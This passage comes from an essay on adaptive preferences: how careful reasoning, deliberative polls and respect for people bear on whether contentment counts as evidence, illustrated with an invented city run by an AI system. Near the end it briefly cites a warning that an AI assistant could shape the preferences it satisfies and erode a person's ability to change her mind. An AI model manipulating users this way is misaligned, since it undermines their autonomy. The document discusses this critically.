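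The political theorist Glen Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, uses schooling to argue that the principle cannot distinguish acceptance that counts from acceptance that does not. Schools force children to learn Boyle's law of gases, but nobody thinks the compulsion makes the law doubtful. Some people whom a state indoctrinates would have supported it anyway, so it is unclear how far the indoctrination explains their acceptance.

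The comparison with Boyle's law suggests an answer to part of this objection. A pupil who doubts the law can test it with a sealed syringe and a pressure gauge, and schools under rival governments teach it too. A pupil who doubts that her country's courts are fair needs a similar check, such as published judgments or newspapers that the government does not control. If she has used such checks, she can reasonably keep her approval after learning who wrote the civics syllabus. If the government controls every source she could consult, her approval should carry little weight. The government may still be good, but someone would have to show that in another way.

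As in the ice cream example, Newey's point about people who would have approved anyway is harder to answer for a single person than for a group. A tester can estimate how common such people are by comparing people who had different schooling, but she cannot identify them individually.

### A suspect origin and good evidence

A toothpaste company might secretly pay dentists to recommend brushing twice a day. A man who follows the advice and then learns about the payments has lost his reason for trusting those dentists, but he would be wrong to conclude that brushing is useless. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy. If he learns from independent studies that brushing prevents decay, he should keep brushing, however he started.

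Rossi avoids the fallacy by limiting what the filter can establish. A suspect origin defeats one justification for an institution and gives people some reason to withdraw support that depended on that justification, but it does not show that the institution is bad. A tester should therefore look for other justifications after a failed origins test.

With preferences, that support often comes from experience, which is harder to assess than a study of tooth decay. Suppose a woman took up running because of a hidden advertisement and has loved it for ten years. Those years are a better guide than the advertisement to whether running suits her. But she may simply have got used to it, like Elster's labourer in the city, and the history of her preference cannot show whether she has.

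### Objectors have a history too

People who reject an arrangement did not form their views in isolation either. Williams says it would be naive to treat our own political convictions, or our opponents', as products of moral reason alone, since both come from an obscure mixture of beliefs, passions and interests. He does not think we should therefore abandon our convictions. If having a cause were enough to discredit a view, the origins test would discredit every government's critics as well as its supporters.

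Newey warns that observers' political leanings are likely to decide whose acceptance they regard as genuine. A government's opponents will see indoctrination in what its supporters consider education. A tester can guard against this by asking both sides the same questions and telling each the whole history, since a selective history could discredit almost any view.

The answers may still differ, because Williams's principle discounts acceptance of a power when that power produced it, and a dissident's rejection of a government rarely has that origin. But dissidents usually want another power in its place. If a former ruling party taught them in its youth clubs that only the party could govern, their support for it is as circular as the islanders' support for the priests.

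### The city

The 800 contented residents of the invented city learn how well the AI system performs mostly from the system itself. It publishes the figures on repairs and spending, chooses what to measure and runs the service for reporting problems. Newey calls this kind of situation a power loop, in which an authority's attempt to justify itself is also an exercise of the power in question. Rossi likens such self-justification to reviewing one's own article. Residents who trust the figures because they trust the system, and trust the system because of the figures, are reasoning in a circle.

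Suppose 500 of the 800 say they prefer the system because it performs well. Of these, 150 mention things they have seen for themselves, such as a bridge that the council left closed for years and the system reopened. The other 350 rely on the published figures. The tester explains to the 350 who compiles the figures and how, and 310 still prefer the system. She can't conclude that their preference was sound, because some may just have found new reasons for it, like the people in the cinema queue. An outside auditor could recount the repairs and check the spending. If the auditor confirms the figures, these residents will have good evidence for a belief they first got from a poor source, and the tester can give it more weight. If the auditor finds that the system ignored half the complaints, the tester should tell the residents and ask them again.

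In Aytac's version of the principle, it matters why the residents have no other source. If the system blocks rival figures, it indirectly coerces the residents. If the local newspaper closed because nobody bought it, there may be no coercion, but the residents' reasoning is just as circular.

The remaining 300 contented residents don't try to justify the system. They say that they are used to it or that local politics no longer interests them. Williams's principle doesn't apply to them, because it tests people's acceptance of a justification and they have not accepted one. The tester could try Christman's approach and show them that people in the city lost interest in planning only after the council had gone, then ask whether this bothers them. Some may be dismayed. If the others are not bothered, she will have learned little, because people who had adapted to losing control would probably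 not be bothered either.

She should put the same questions to the 200 who want the council back. Many of the older ones went to council-run schools, where teachers told them that every good citizen had a duty to elect the council. If that is still their only reason, their support is as circular as their neighbours' trust in the published figures. If they want the council back because they once voted out a bad mayor and noticed the difference, they have evidence independent of their schooling.

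## The deliberation test: would the preference persist after careful reasoning?

A person who learns how she came to have a preference still has to decide whether to keep it. In the deliberation test, the tester gives her time and help to reason about that decision, alone or with others, and then asks her again what she prefers. Suppose a nurse started working nights because her hospital had no day posts, and now says she prefers nights. She could spend an evening listing the benefits and drawbacks of night work, and then argue about it with her sister, who thinks it is ruining her health. If she still prefers nights afterwards, her preference passes the test.

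Deliberation usually turns up facts and memories, so this test overlaps with the full-information and origins tests. It also requires the person to weigh the reasons by her own standards. This respects her judgment, but her standards may have adapted along with her preference.

### Endorsing a preference on reflection

The simplest version of the test needs only one person. In the 1970s the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that people act autonomously when they endorse, on reflection, the desires they act on. Their accounts put desires in a hierarchy, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is about first-order desires, such as a smoker's wish that she did not want cigarettes. If she smokes anyway, she acts on a desire she does not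 endorse.

Frankfurt and Dworkin asked which decisions deserve protection from interference. If a decision expresses a person's values, other people should respect it even if they would have chosen differently. If she acts against her own better judgment, her decision has a weaker claim to that protection. For Frankfurt, it doesn't matter where her values came from, as long as she identifies with the desire she acts on.

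A tester can apply this idea by asking the nurse whether, having thought about it, she is glad that she prefers nights. Some desires that pass Brandt's procedure can fail this test. The alcoholic passed that procedure because no fact about drink weakened his craving, but he fails this test if he wishes he did not have the craving.

### Friedman's obedient wife

In 1986, Marilyn Friedman described a case that poses a problem for this idea. As Colburn retells it, a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's view, her reluctance should give way because she does not endorse it. Friedman thinks the woman may be more autonomous if she acts on her reluctance and tries to get rid of her wish to be obedient. Colburn agrees that this is the more natural judgment.

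In another version that Colburn mentions, the wish for obedience leads the wife to suppress her reluctance without noticing. The first wife reports a conflict that the tester can ask about, but this one washes the dishes contentedly and approves of her own contentment. She therefore passes easily, although her upbringing has affected her more deeply.

The tester could also ask the wife whether she endorses her wish to be obedient. She may well endorse it, because she believes that a good wife obeys. The tester can then ask whether she endorses that belief, and so on. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that this series has no natural end. If Frankfurt and Dworkin want to stop it at a particular endorsement, they have to explain what gives that endorsement authority without another one behind it.

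Frankfurt replied that the series ends when a person commits herself wholeheartedly, meaning that she has no reservations and sees no reason to deliberate further. She may be mistaken, but so may anyone who finishes deliberating. This is a fair account of why people stop deliberating, but it is much less useful for detecting adaptation, because a thoroughly adapted person has no reservations either. Some people also have good reasons to be ambivalent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter on mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions, and Marina Oshana on people living in a racist society. A test that required wholeheartedness would flag many of them and pass the wife whose reluctance has disappeared.

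Dworkin had a further condition that might help, which Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, calls procedural independence: nothing may influence the person's reflection in a way that makes it alien to her. A woman whose approval comes from a hypnotist fails this condition. But to apply it to the obedient wife, as with Christman's similar condition, the tester has to judge whether her upbringing impaired her reflection.

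Friedman proposes to stop ranking desires by level. A person would try to fit all her desires together, and could revise a general ideal because it conflicted with a particular want. A tester who followed this proposal would give the wife's dislike of washing up as much attention as her belief in obedience. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, uses only conditions that do not dictate what anyone should want, but applies them to a person's past and future as well as her present. This suggests asking the wife how she came to defer to her husband and whether she could still change her mind later, as well as what she thinks today.

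Neither suggestion helps much with a wife who has always believed in obedience, has no contrary desires left and expects to go on as she is. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, Khader (2009) uses examples from development work to reach the more radical conclusion that no account of how people reason picks out the right preferences, and that a tester therefore also needs a theory of what is good for people.

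### Khader's definition

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about gender and development, built a definition on this conclusion in a book published in 2011. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* sets it out. A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. It formed in conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
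3. It is one that "we believe people might be persuaded to transform" by scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions.

Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because that would portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. Her definition therefore differs from one that requires narrow options to have helped produce the preference. But her third condition is still partly causal, since a preference that would disappear in better conditions probably depends on the bad ones.

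The "we" in the third condition are the people considering whether to intervene. The condition is about what they believe would happen, so the test is hypothetical and depends on how well they know the person. Khader also combines the deliberation test with the restored-options test, because the person both examines her preference and gets better conditions.

An actual test could separate the two. Suppose that 400 underweight women in poor households eat only after the men and boys have finished, and say that this is how it should be. An aid agency divides them at random into four groups of 100. One group joins discussions about the custom, another gets enough food for the whole family, another gets both, and the last gets neither. A year later, 95 of the women who got neither still prefer to eat last, compared with 85 of those who had only the discussions, 40 of those who had only the food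 and 30 of those who had both. The food made most of the difference. If the agency had given every woman both, it might have concluded that the discussions had changed their minds, when many had preferred to eat last because food was short.

Khader warns testers about this kind of mistake and two others. The first is to treat a choice among bad options as a sign of what someone wants overall. Baber makes the same complaint about Nussbaum's reading of Jayamma. The second is to overlook trade-offs that circumstances force on people. A woman may agree to unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing would anger him and she would lose her income and physical safety. She does not prefer the risk for its own sake, and she has not failed to stand up for herself. The third is to mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a deprived one.

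To avoid these errors, Khader wants the people who intervene to start from an intentionally vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned. Khader calls this approach deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionism is the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The women in the example would help decide what counts as eating well in their village and how to bring it about.

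The approach works best when people want to flourish and disagree only about the means. Khader admits that some people do not want to flourish, and that they are the difficult cases for her theory. The third condition also excludes anyone whose preference would survive both scrutiny and better conditions. If the obedient wife would still believe in obedience after years of discussion and with a good income of her own, her preference is not inappropriately adaptive by this definition, however much it harms her. A critic could say that the definition is wrong to leave her out. Khader could answer that someone who has thought so long about her life, with real alternatives, deserves to have her view accepted.

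### Respect for the person being tested

Under Khader's definition, a preference's content can count against it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that this fails to respect people. Terlazzo mainly criticizes Nussbaum, who holds that governments should secure certain central capabilities, including education and bodily health, for everyone. Terlazzo reads Nussbaum as treating a preference as adaptive when deprivation has prevented someone from valuing one of these capabilities. Terlazzo thinks the criticism also applies to openly perfectionist accounts such as Khader's.

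Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect. "Primary recognition respect" means letting people live by their own convictions, and a government following Nussbaum's approach can show it by offering people opportunities without requiring anyone to use them. "Secondary recognition respect" means treating people as authorities on their own good. A government can permit a choice and still fail to show this second kind. Terlazzo's example is a woman who wants genital cutting because she sincerely finds uncut genitals ugly. If the state allows the operation but announces that no such conviction could be part of a flourishing life, it tells her that she is wrong about her own good, whatever reasons she gives.

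Terlazzo also argues that the theory treats people unequally. Two women might both believe that girls should not go to school, though one had a good education and the other had none. If only deprivation makes a preference adaptive, a tester will accept that the educated woman's view is her own and discount the other's. Even if the other woman then goes to school as an adult, considers the question for years and still holds her view, she has not yet come to value education properly by Nussbaum's standard, as Terlazzo understands it. The tester will therefore keep discounting her view until she changes it, so a woman whom society has already wronged cannot gain the authority that the luckier woman had from the start.

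Terlazzo suggests another standard, under which a preference is adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to want to have it after reflecting carefully in better circumstances. A tester could still use a list like Nussbaum's to see where people may have lacked the chance to think freely. But a preference that persisted after reflection with good alternatives available would count as the person's own, whatever its content.

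Khader's third condition provides a similar way out, so the complaint about the two women has less force against her than against Nussbaum. Weimer (2017), in *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences*, points out that Khader and Terlazzo still differ. Khader would clear a preference if the person would keep it in better conditions, while Terlazzo would clear it only if the person has kept it, on reflection, with better options available. Terlazzo's rule doesn't require anyone to guess what the person would choose, but it gives people whose options are still poor no way to clear even a sound preference.

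Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences* that autonomy-based theories in general are more disrespectful than the alternatives, because officials who think a poor woman's preferences are not autonomous are especially likely to ignore what she says about her own life. Khader thinks it is better to say that the woman reasons well but has a preference that harms her, and to assume that people generally want their own flourishing. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Khader infers what preferences are like from premises about how to treat people. Telling the obedient wife that her wish for obedience is not her own might be insulting and useless, but the claim could still be true.

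Weimer proposes a compromise in which a preference is adaptive only if it is both harmful and non-autonomous. The tester first asks whether the person had any alternatives that she could take seriously. If she did, the tester treats the preference as her own and leaves it alone, even if it harms her and the alternatives look worthless to everyone else. If she had none, the tester then asks whether the preference is compatible with basic flourishing. This test produces few false positives, but it wouldn't count a clinically depressed man's refusal of help as adaptive if he had seriously considered some other course. Weimer accepts missing such cases because he thinks respect for people's agency should come before political usefulness.

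His account also clarifies what should count as deliberation. Someone brainwashed by a cult can reason carefully about how to serve it. This reasoning does not make her preference for serving the cult her own, because she never asks whether to have it. A tester should therefore check that the person can seriously imagine preferring something else before treating her reflection as evidence.

Some people will refuse to deliberate. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) points out that communities hold some values sacred, and that weighing a sacred value against other things violates it. A believer might refuse to discuss what would persuade her to give up her faith, just as a parent would refuse to discuss a price for a child. Her refusal does not show that the value is deformed, and the tester should record no result. Pressing her could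 also harm her, since people who lose the values that give their lives meaning may become distressed and less able to act.

### When careful reasoning can end in different places

Even if the nurse can seriously consider day work and reasons as well as anyone could ask, her conclusion may still depend on how she reasons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem for the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. The idealized person might have more information, more time, a better imagination or more consistent beliefs. Carlsmith argues that different reasonable ways of idealizing the same person can lead to different values, and that there may be no neutral way to choose among them.

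One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would have this effect on her too has to decide whether careful reflection includes reading it. Before reading it, she sees the book as a form of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it opened her eyes. On the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about value that could show which judgment is right.

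Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure. The first is to look for one that is best for everybody. Full information is the most promising candidate, but knowing all the facts does not settle how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. The second is to let the person's present attitudes decide. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to want, and then her attitudes cannot settle which procedure to use. This approach also gives authority over all her other values to her views about method, much as Dworkin's account gave authority to the wife's wish for obedience. The third is to ask which procedure she would choose once idealized. That is circular, and almost any process that changes people's values, including brainwashing, can produce people who approve of it.

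Carlsmith does not conclude that reflection is useless, because different procedures might give the same answer, or at least overlap a great deal. For example, he doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would want to spend his life eating bricks. Where the procedures give different answers, he thinks people have to decide for themselves what to value, because no hypothetical self has already settled the question.

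When two careful procedures disagree, a tester who treats reflection only as evidence of what is good, as in the reply to Enoch, can say that one of them is wrong. But she cannot tell which one to believe without other evidence about what is good for the nurse.

A test that must give a single answer is therefore reliable only when reasonable procedures lead to the same answer. The tester can check this in much the same way as the doctor could with the two films, by having the nurse reflect alone one week, with her sister the next, and later with colleagues on both shifts. If her answer varies, deliberation does not settle the matter. When a decision cannot wait, the tester and the nurse can agree on a procedure before either knows the result, and the tester should admit that another procedure might have led to a different decision.

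Carlsmith discusses another useful check, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, its success is a reason for suspicion. When a sister could have talked the nurse into either shift, the nurse's preference is better evidence of the sister's persuasiveness than of the shift's merits. The check is imperfect, since people also grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that attachment illegitimate.

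### Deliberative polls

Social scientists have studied groups of citizens who reason together under fairly controlled conditions. In a Deliberative Poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together for a few days to discuss the issues, then ask the same questions again. The participants do not have to reach agreement.

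*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of an experiment called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at about the same times but did not deliberate.

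The researchers designed the weekend to counter two known problems with group discussion. When most members of a group lean the same way, they hear more arguments on that side and often become more extreme. People also adjust their opinions to match those around them. The participants therefore read briefing materials, vetted by experts with opposing views, that gave the case for and against each proposal. Moderators led groups of about 13 through the arguments without revealing their own opinions, and the groups questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody voted in public, and participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires.

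Some opinions changed a great deal. The share of Republicans who wanted to reduce the number of refugees resettled in the United States fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% afterwards. Republican support for continuing to protect people brought to the country illegally as children from deportation rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats became less keen on some of the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply at the start, but not on a Green New Deal. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

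The weekend probably exposed one-sided information and party loyalty among the Republicans more than adaptation. Fishkin and colleagues expected opinions to change because partisans had mostly heard one side, and the Republicans had not been deprived of alternatives and left to make do with what remained. The shift in their opinions about refugees therefore doesn't show that their earlier opinions were deformed. A preference can fail the deliberation test for many reasons, and the tester needs the person's history or the restored-options test to find out whether narrow options were one of them.

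The results suggest that discussion has effects that reading does not. In earlier Deliberative Polls that separated the two, people who only received the information changed their minds little or not at all. Discussion may have helped participants to understand and weigh the arguments. But they also spent a weekend in the same small groups, and the organisers expected this to make members of the two parties like one another more. Someone who has grown fond of a fellow participant may adopt their view for that reason alone. Confidential questionnaires protect people who disagree with the group, but they cannot prevent this.

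Deliberative polls have the same limit as surveys of informed opinion. If the whole population has adapted its preferences, the participants might not raise the arguments against those preferences. Balanced briefing materials can supply some of these arguments, provided that their writers have not adapted too.

### Whether the changes lasted

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again. They combined each person's answers on the 26 most polarized proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. The participants' scores had changed significantly by the end of the weekend. Ten months later the scores had moved much of the way back, and the long-term effect on policy opinions, compared with the control group, seemed to disappear.

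Other effects lasted longer. Compared with the control group, participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. After ten months, though not straight after the weekend, they were also better at identifying which party controlled each house of Congress. Just before the election, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening that the weekend set off, especially among people with moderate views.

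That is a remarkably large effect for one weekend a year earlier, and people who agree to fly to Dallas to talk about politics may differ from those who only fill in surveys. The researchers looked for such differences. At the start, the two groups were about equally willing to credit their opponents with good reasons, and they differed significantly on only two of seven questions about general political knowledge. They also remained comparable as people dropped out of the surveys. These similarities make it more plausible that the weekend caused the effect, but the groups may still have differed in ways that nobody measured.

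Fishkin and colleagues are not troubled by the return to earlier policy opinions, because they want to know what the public thinks when it has just considered the issues properly. People later forget arguments and go back to their usual friends and news sources. The return is harder to interpret in a test of deformed preferences. A preference that weakens during deliberation and recovers when people go home may depend on their surroundings, as an adaptive preference would. It may equally be a settled view that an unusual weekend temporarily disturbed. A tester could learn more by later asking participants to recall the arguments that changed their minds. If they remember the arguments and now reject them, their present view has a better claim to count as their considered view than if they have forgotten them.

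The confidence people gain from deliberating may matter more than their changes of opinion when the question is whether they accept having no say. Someone who thinks her opinions are not worth hearing has a reason to leave decisions to others, and she may describe this as contentment. If she deliberates with other people, finds that they take her seriously and then wants a say, her earlier contentment probably came partly from her low opinion of herself.

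### AI in the discussion

Deliberative polls are expensive, which limits how many people can take part. AI systems could reduce the cost by doing some of the moderators' work. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an early and much-discussed experiment, the "Habermas Machine", which used a language model far weaker than those of 2026. Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, the members criticised the most popular one, and the system revised it. The study involved 5,734 people, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards.

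This shows that an AI system could help people find common ground, but not that the common ground was sound. The system looked for wording that members would endorse, given what they already thought. If all the members had adapted to the same limits, the most popular statement would probably reflect that adaptation closely. The participants also exchanged views only through the system, so they had less opportunity than the voters in Dallas to question each other's assumptions. A tester would need to add the missing arguments herself and record each person's opinion separately from the group's statement.

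More recently, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues asked in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* whether an AI moderator of live discussion can spread the benefits of deliberation beyond small gatherings and make people more deliberative voters. Such a moderator organises the conversation and leaves the reasoning to the participants, so it suits the deliberation test better than a system that drafts conclusions for them. It also comes close to the role that people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey most often wanted AI to have in community decisions.

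### The city

In the invented city, the tester could invite 260 of the 1,000 residents to a weekend of discussion about the AI system and the old council. A random selection would include about 208 contented residents and 52 who want the council back, so a typical group of 13 would have ten supporters of the system and three objectors. She would need briefing materials and experts to make up for the shortage of arguments against the system, and she could have half the groups hear those arguments first. Suppose 140 of the 208 still prefer the system at the end of the weekend, and 190 do ten months later. The 50 who went back to their old view may have forgotten what they heard, or they may have stopped caring about a council they could not restore. She should ask them which, and she should also find out how the 140 reached their conclusion. If most of them say a good government repairs roads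 quickly and wastes no money, they are judging the system by the standard it has used in its own reports for ten years. They may still have weighed everything carefully, as Friedman's wife might weigh her conduct against her ideal of obedience. The tester could run the same weekend in a similar city that kept its council and compare the standards people use there. If residents of that city often mention being able to dismiss their rulers, and the 140 hardly ever do, the loss of control has probably changed what the 140 expect of a government as well as which government they prefer.

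## What passing or failing a test shows

All four tests together will show that some residents of the invented city had preferences that depended on a missing option or on facts they did not know. A tester may want to discount those preferences, but doing so assumes that such dependence is a fault, and several philosophers doubt that adaptation is a fault.

### Whether adaptation explains anything

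In a 2017 article, the philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that adaptive preferences are a red herring. Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but claims that if they are, it must be for some reason other than that the person adapted. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) opposes this view.

Three invented people illustrate the argument. Ana, like the child in Nussbaum's example, has accepted that she cannot fly. Bea has no money and nowhere to go, and has come to think that being hit by her husband is an acceptable part of marriage. Cora has savings and a sister who would take her in, but her church taught her to think the same as Bea. Ana and Bea have adapted to narrow options and Cora has not, yet only Bea's and Cora's attitudes are troubling. Both of them put up with violence, so a tester who wanted to protect them could look for violence and ignore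 how their attitudes formed.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational. On Breakey's account of this defence, an adaptive preference is rational if the person who has it would endorse it on examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, so long as she could autonomously keep it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents hoped to get rich from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. Amy is now free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, however her enthusiasm began.

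Bruckner's standard is close to the endorsement on reflection that Frankfurt and Dworkin proposed, and Friedman's obedient wife would meet it too. Bruckner admits that the standard needs a better account of reflection. Careless reflection could lead someone to endorse contradictory preferences, while requiring full information would be too strict. Breakey adds that people would not endorse an adaptation based on a mistake. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus described young women who devoted themselves to their looks because men valued them only for pleasure. If the women had known of other ways to be happy, they might have adapted differently. The full-information test therefore has some use even on Bruckner's view.

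Dorsey and Bruckner both ask whether something is wrong with the preference. Their arguments leave open whether the preference is evidence of how well the thing preferred serves the person. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees will be right on some days, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. Similarly, if the city's residents would have come to like any system they could not change, their liking this one is almost no evidence of how well it serves them. Their preference may still be rational, and they may be better off for having it.

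### Lost autonomy and faulty reasoning

Other philosophers think adaptation can itself be a fault, or at least involve one. Colburn holds that people whose wants come from a hidden influence have not decided for themselves. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, applies this idea to a woman who gave up her dream of becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher had subtly undermined her. She does not share the teacher's view of women, so learning the cause gives her a reason to think again. If she had given up the dream because she lacked talent, learning this need not have unsettled her.

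In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. The reply is somewhat persuasive in harmless cases, such as the cinemagoers who wanted ice cream because of hidden frames. The appeal to autonomy also supports part of Dorsey's argument. The hidden frames did not narrow anyone's options, so if the fault is a loss of autonomy, adaptation is only one of its causes.

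*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey more directly, by identifying an error in which the unavailability of an option plays an essential part. In the article's example, a woman judges cars on several criteria and ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior because she has a long drive to work. If the efficient car is unavailable, she can sensibly buy the other one, but it would be a mistake to decide that fuel efficiency now matters less to her, because her drive is just as long. The article is mainly about a related mistake, in which a person changes what a criterion means. For instance, a buyer who meant a quiet ride by "comfortable" might start to mean soft seats once she can no longer get the quiet car.

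On this account, Ana's acceptance is harmless because she stopped hoping to fly without having to persuade herself that flying would be dull. The account also suggests that the tester ask residents whose priorities have changed what else has changed in their lives. Suppose a man used to care more about being able to dismiss a government than about quick repairs, and now cares more about repairs. If he has since taken a job that depends on the buses, he has a reason to care more about the roads. If nothing has changed except that he can no longer dismiss a government, he has probably made the same mistake as the buyer. The tester cannot use this method on residents who were children when the council closed, because they had no earlier ranking to revise.

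### Bad beforehand and good afterwards

Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be bad for a person before it forms and good for her afterwards, because some experiences change what people care about. For example, a stonemason might have had a better life in law, but masonry now satisfies her wants better than law would. Terlazzo claims that both judgments can be true on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

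If Rosa Terlazzo is right, intervening after an adaptive preference has formed may do harm, which matters for how a tester responds to a failed test. Virginia Tech's *Rosa Terlazzo Speaks on Adaptive Preference Interventions* (2019) contrasts this with the usual assumption that adaptive preferences always involve settling for something worse, so interventions against them always make people better off.

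A tester should say whose decision her result is meant to inform. Suppose a city replaced its council with an AI system ten years ago, and the residents are content. Their contentment is weak evidence that a neighbouring city should adopt the system, but it may be good evidence that abruptly restoring the council would upset the lives residents have built around the system.

### Contentment with disability

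Disabled people on average rate their well-being no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many do not want a cure and refuse one when offered. Most people without disabilities find this hard to believe because they imagine becoming disabled as one of the worst things that could happen to them. Begon describes how tempting it is to explain the disagreement by saying that disabled people have simply adapted to terrible circumstances. That explanation would let everyone else disregard what disabled people say and go on thinking of disability as a tragedy.

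*What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) examines two objections to this explanation from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes. The first is that people who give it often commit testimonial injustice, meaning that they believe a speaker less because of a prejudice against her group. The second is that the explanation proves too much. Someone could use it just as easily to dismiss a gay man who says he is happy to be gay, or a woman who says she is happy to be a woman. In both cases, many people once thought it common sense that the speaker was worse off.

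The restored-options test could wrongly flag a preference as deformed. A deaf woman who turns down a treatment that would let her hear passes the restore-now version. She might well fail the never-lost version, because if she had always been able to hear, she would probably want to keep her hearing. But a hearing man could fail too, because he might not want to hear if he had been born deaf and grown up among deaf friends. A tester who examined only deaf people would find suspect preferences only among the deaf, and might attribute them to deafness.

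Marsh thinks Barnes's objections are stronger against some doubts than others. A woman who says she values being deaf is describing her own attitudes, and others should generally believe her. But if she says she would have been no happier with hearing, she is comparing her life with one she may never have experienced. Her testimony would be stronger if she used to hear, or if studies found that people who become deaf fare as well as others. Marsh observes that hearing people are in no better position when they say deafness would make them miserable. Claims about disabled people in general are even harder to support, because their testimony varies. In one study, 58% of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

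A false alarm does particular harm here because officials and doctors already tend to discount what disabled people say. Once they regard a disabled woman's contentment as a symptom, they may treat her protests as another. Barnes proposes reserving the diagnosis for preferences that clearly clash with the rest of a person's life, for example with what makes her anxious or afraid. Begon replies that this would miss women who have calmly accepted everyday sexism. It could also flag people who find their lives stressful but would not change them. Missed cases do harm too, since a university may see no need for ramps if nobody complains.

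Begon's own solution is to separate the question of how well a person's life is going from the question of what she is owed as a matter of justice, since a preference might help to answer one but not the other. Suppose that a man who uses a wheelchair decides against university because the universities near him treat disabled students badly. He knows why he made the decision and stands by it, so it is a good guide to his interests as things are, but it is a poor guide to whether he has received what he is owed, because he would have liked a university that he could use comfortably. Begon would provide that university and ask him what it should be like. If he had instead come to believe that university is not for people like him, he might need to discuss that belief with others as well as have better buildings.

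A preference can also be unreliable without raising any question of justice. Begon's example is a deaf person who, because of hidden influences, prefers not to listen to music and not to take part in politics. Both preferences may be poor guides to that person's interests, but only the second concerns something people are owed. In the city, then, a resident can be right that her life is going well under the AI system, but her contentment is weak evidence about whether she is entitled to a say in how it governs.

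### Judging preferences by a fixed list of goods

A tester could avoid many of these difficulties by judging preferences on their content. She would list things that are good for everyone, such as health and education, and discount any preference that was formed under narrow options and leads a person away from them. Nussbaum takes roughly this approach. Begon points out that it makes careful thought much less important. If a woman wants economic independence without having thought about it, but accepts physical abuse after careful thought, the tester should trust her desire for independence.

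The approach deals easily with Bea and Cora, and nobody has to work out what either of them would want in different circumstances. Its drawback is that people who reject something on the list cannot defend their view by giving reasons, because the list already determines what is good. Barnes argues that Nussbaum's list treats disabled lives as worse than similar lives without disability, because it includes goods such as physical health. Begon thinks a more abstract list could avoid this. If the list contains mobility instead of walking, a wheelchair user who gets around easily has that good. But an abstract list settles fewer disputes, because people can agree that everyone needs mobility and still disagree about who has it.

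Writers on AI have taken up similar ideas, partly because AI systems can influence the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns of an AI assistant that does what a person asks while gradually reducing her ability to change her mind. It draws on Sen and Nussbaum to argue that satisfying a preference the system induced is different from flourishing. But it describes flourishing in terms of commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision, so anyone applying it would still need something like the full-information and deliberation tests. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also argues that AI should promote flourishing. It describes theories on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them, but does not choose between these and theories based on desire or pleasure.

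Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue most firmly against using people's preferences as the target for AI. They note that roughly nine in ten survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through personal connections. They regard tolerance of such practices as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, and conclude that an AI trained to share it would help keep those institutions in place. They would instead hold AI systems to a fixed minimum standard. A system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, using only accurate, honest and lawful means. Above that minimum, it can adapt to local values.

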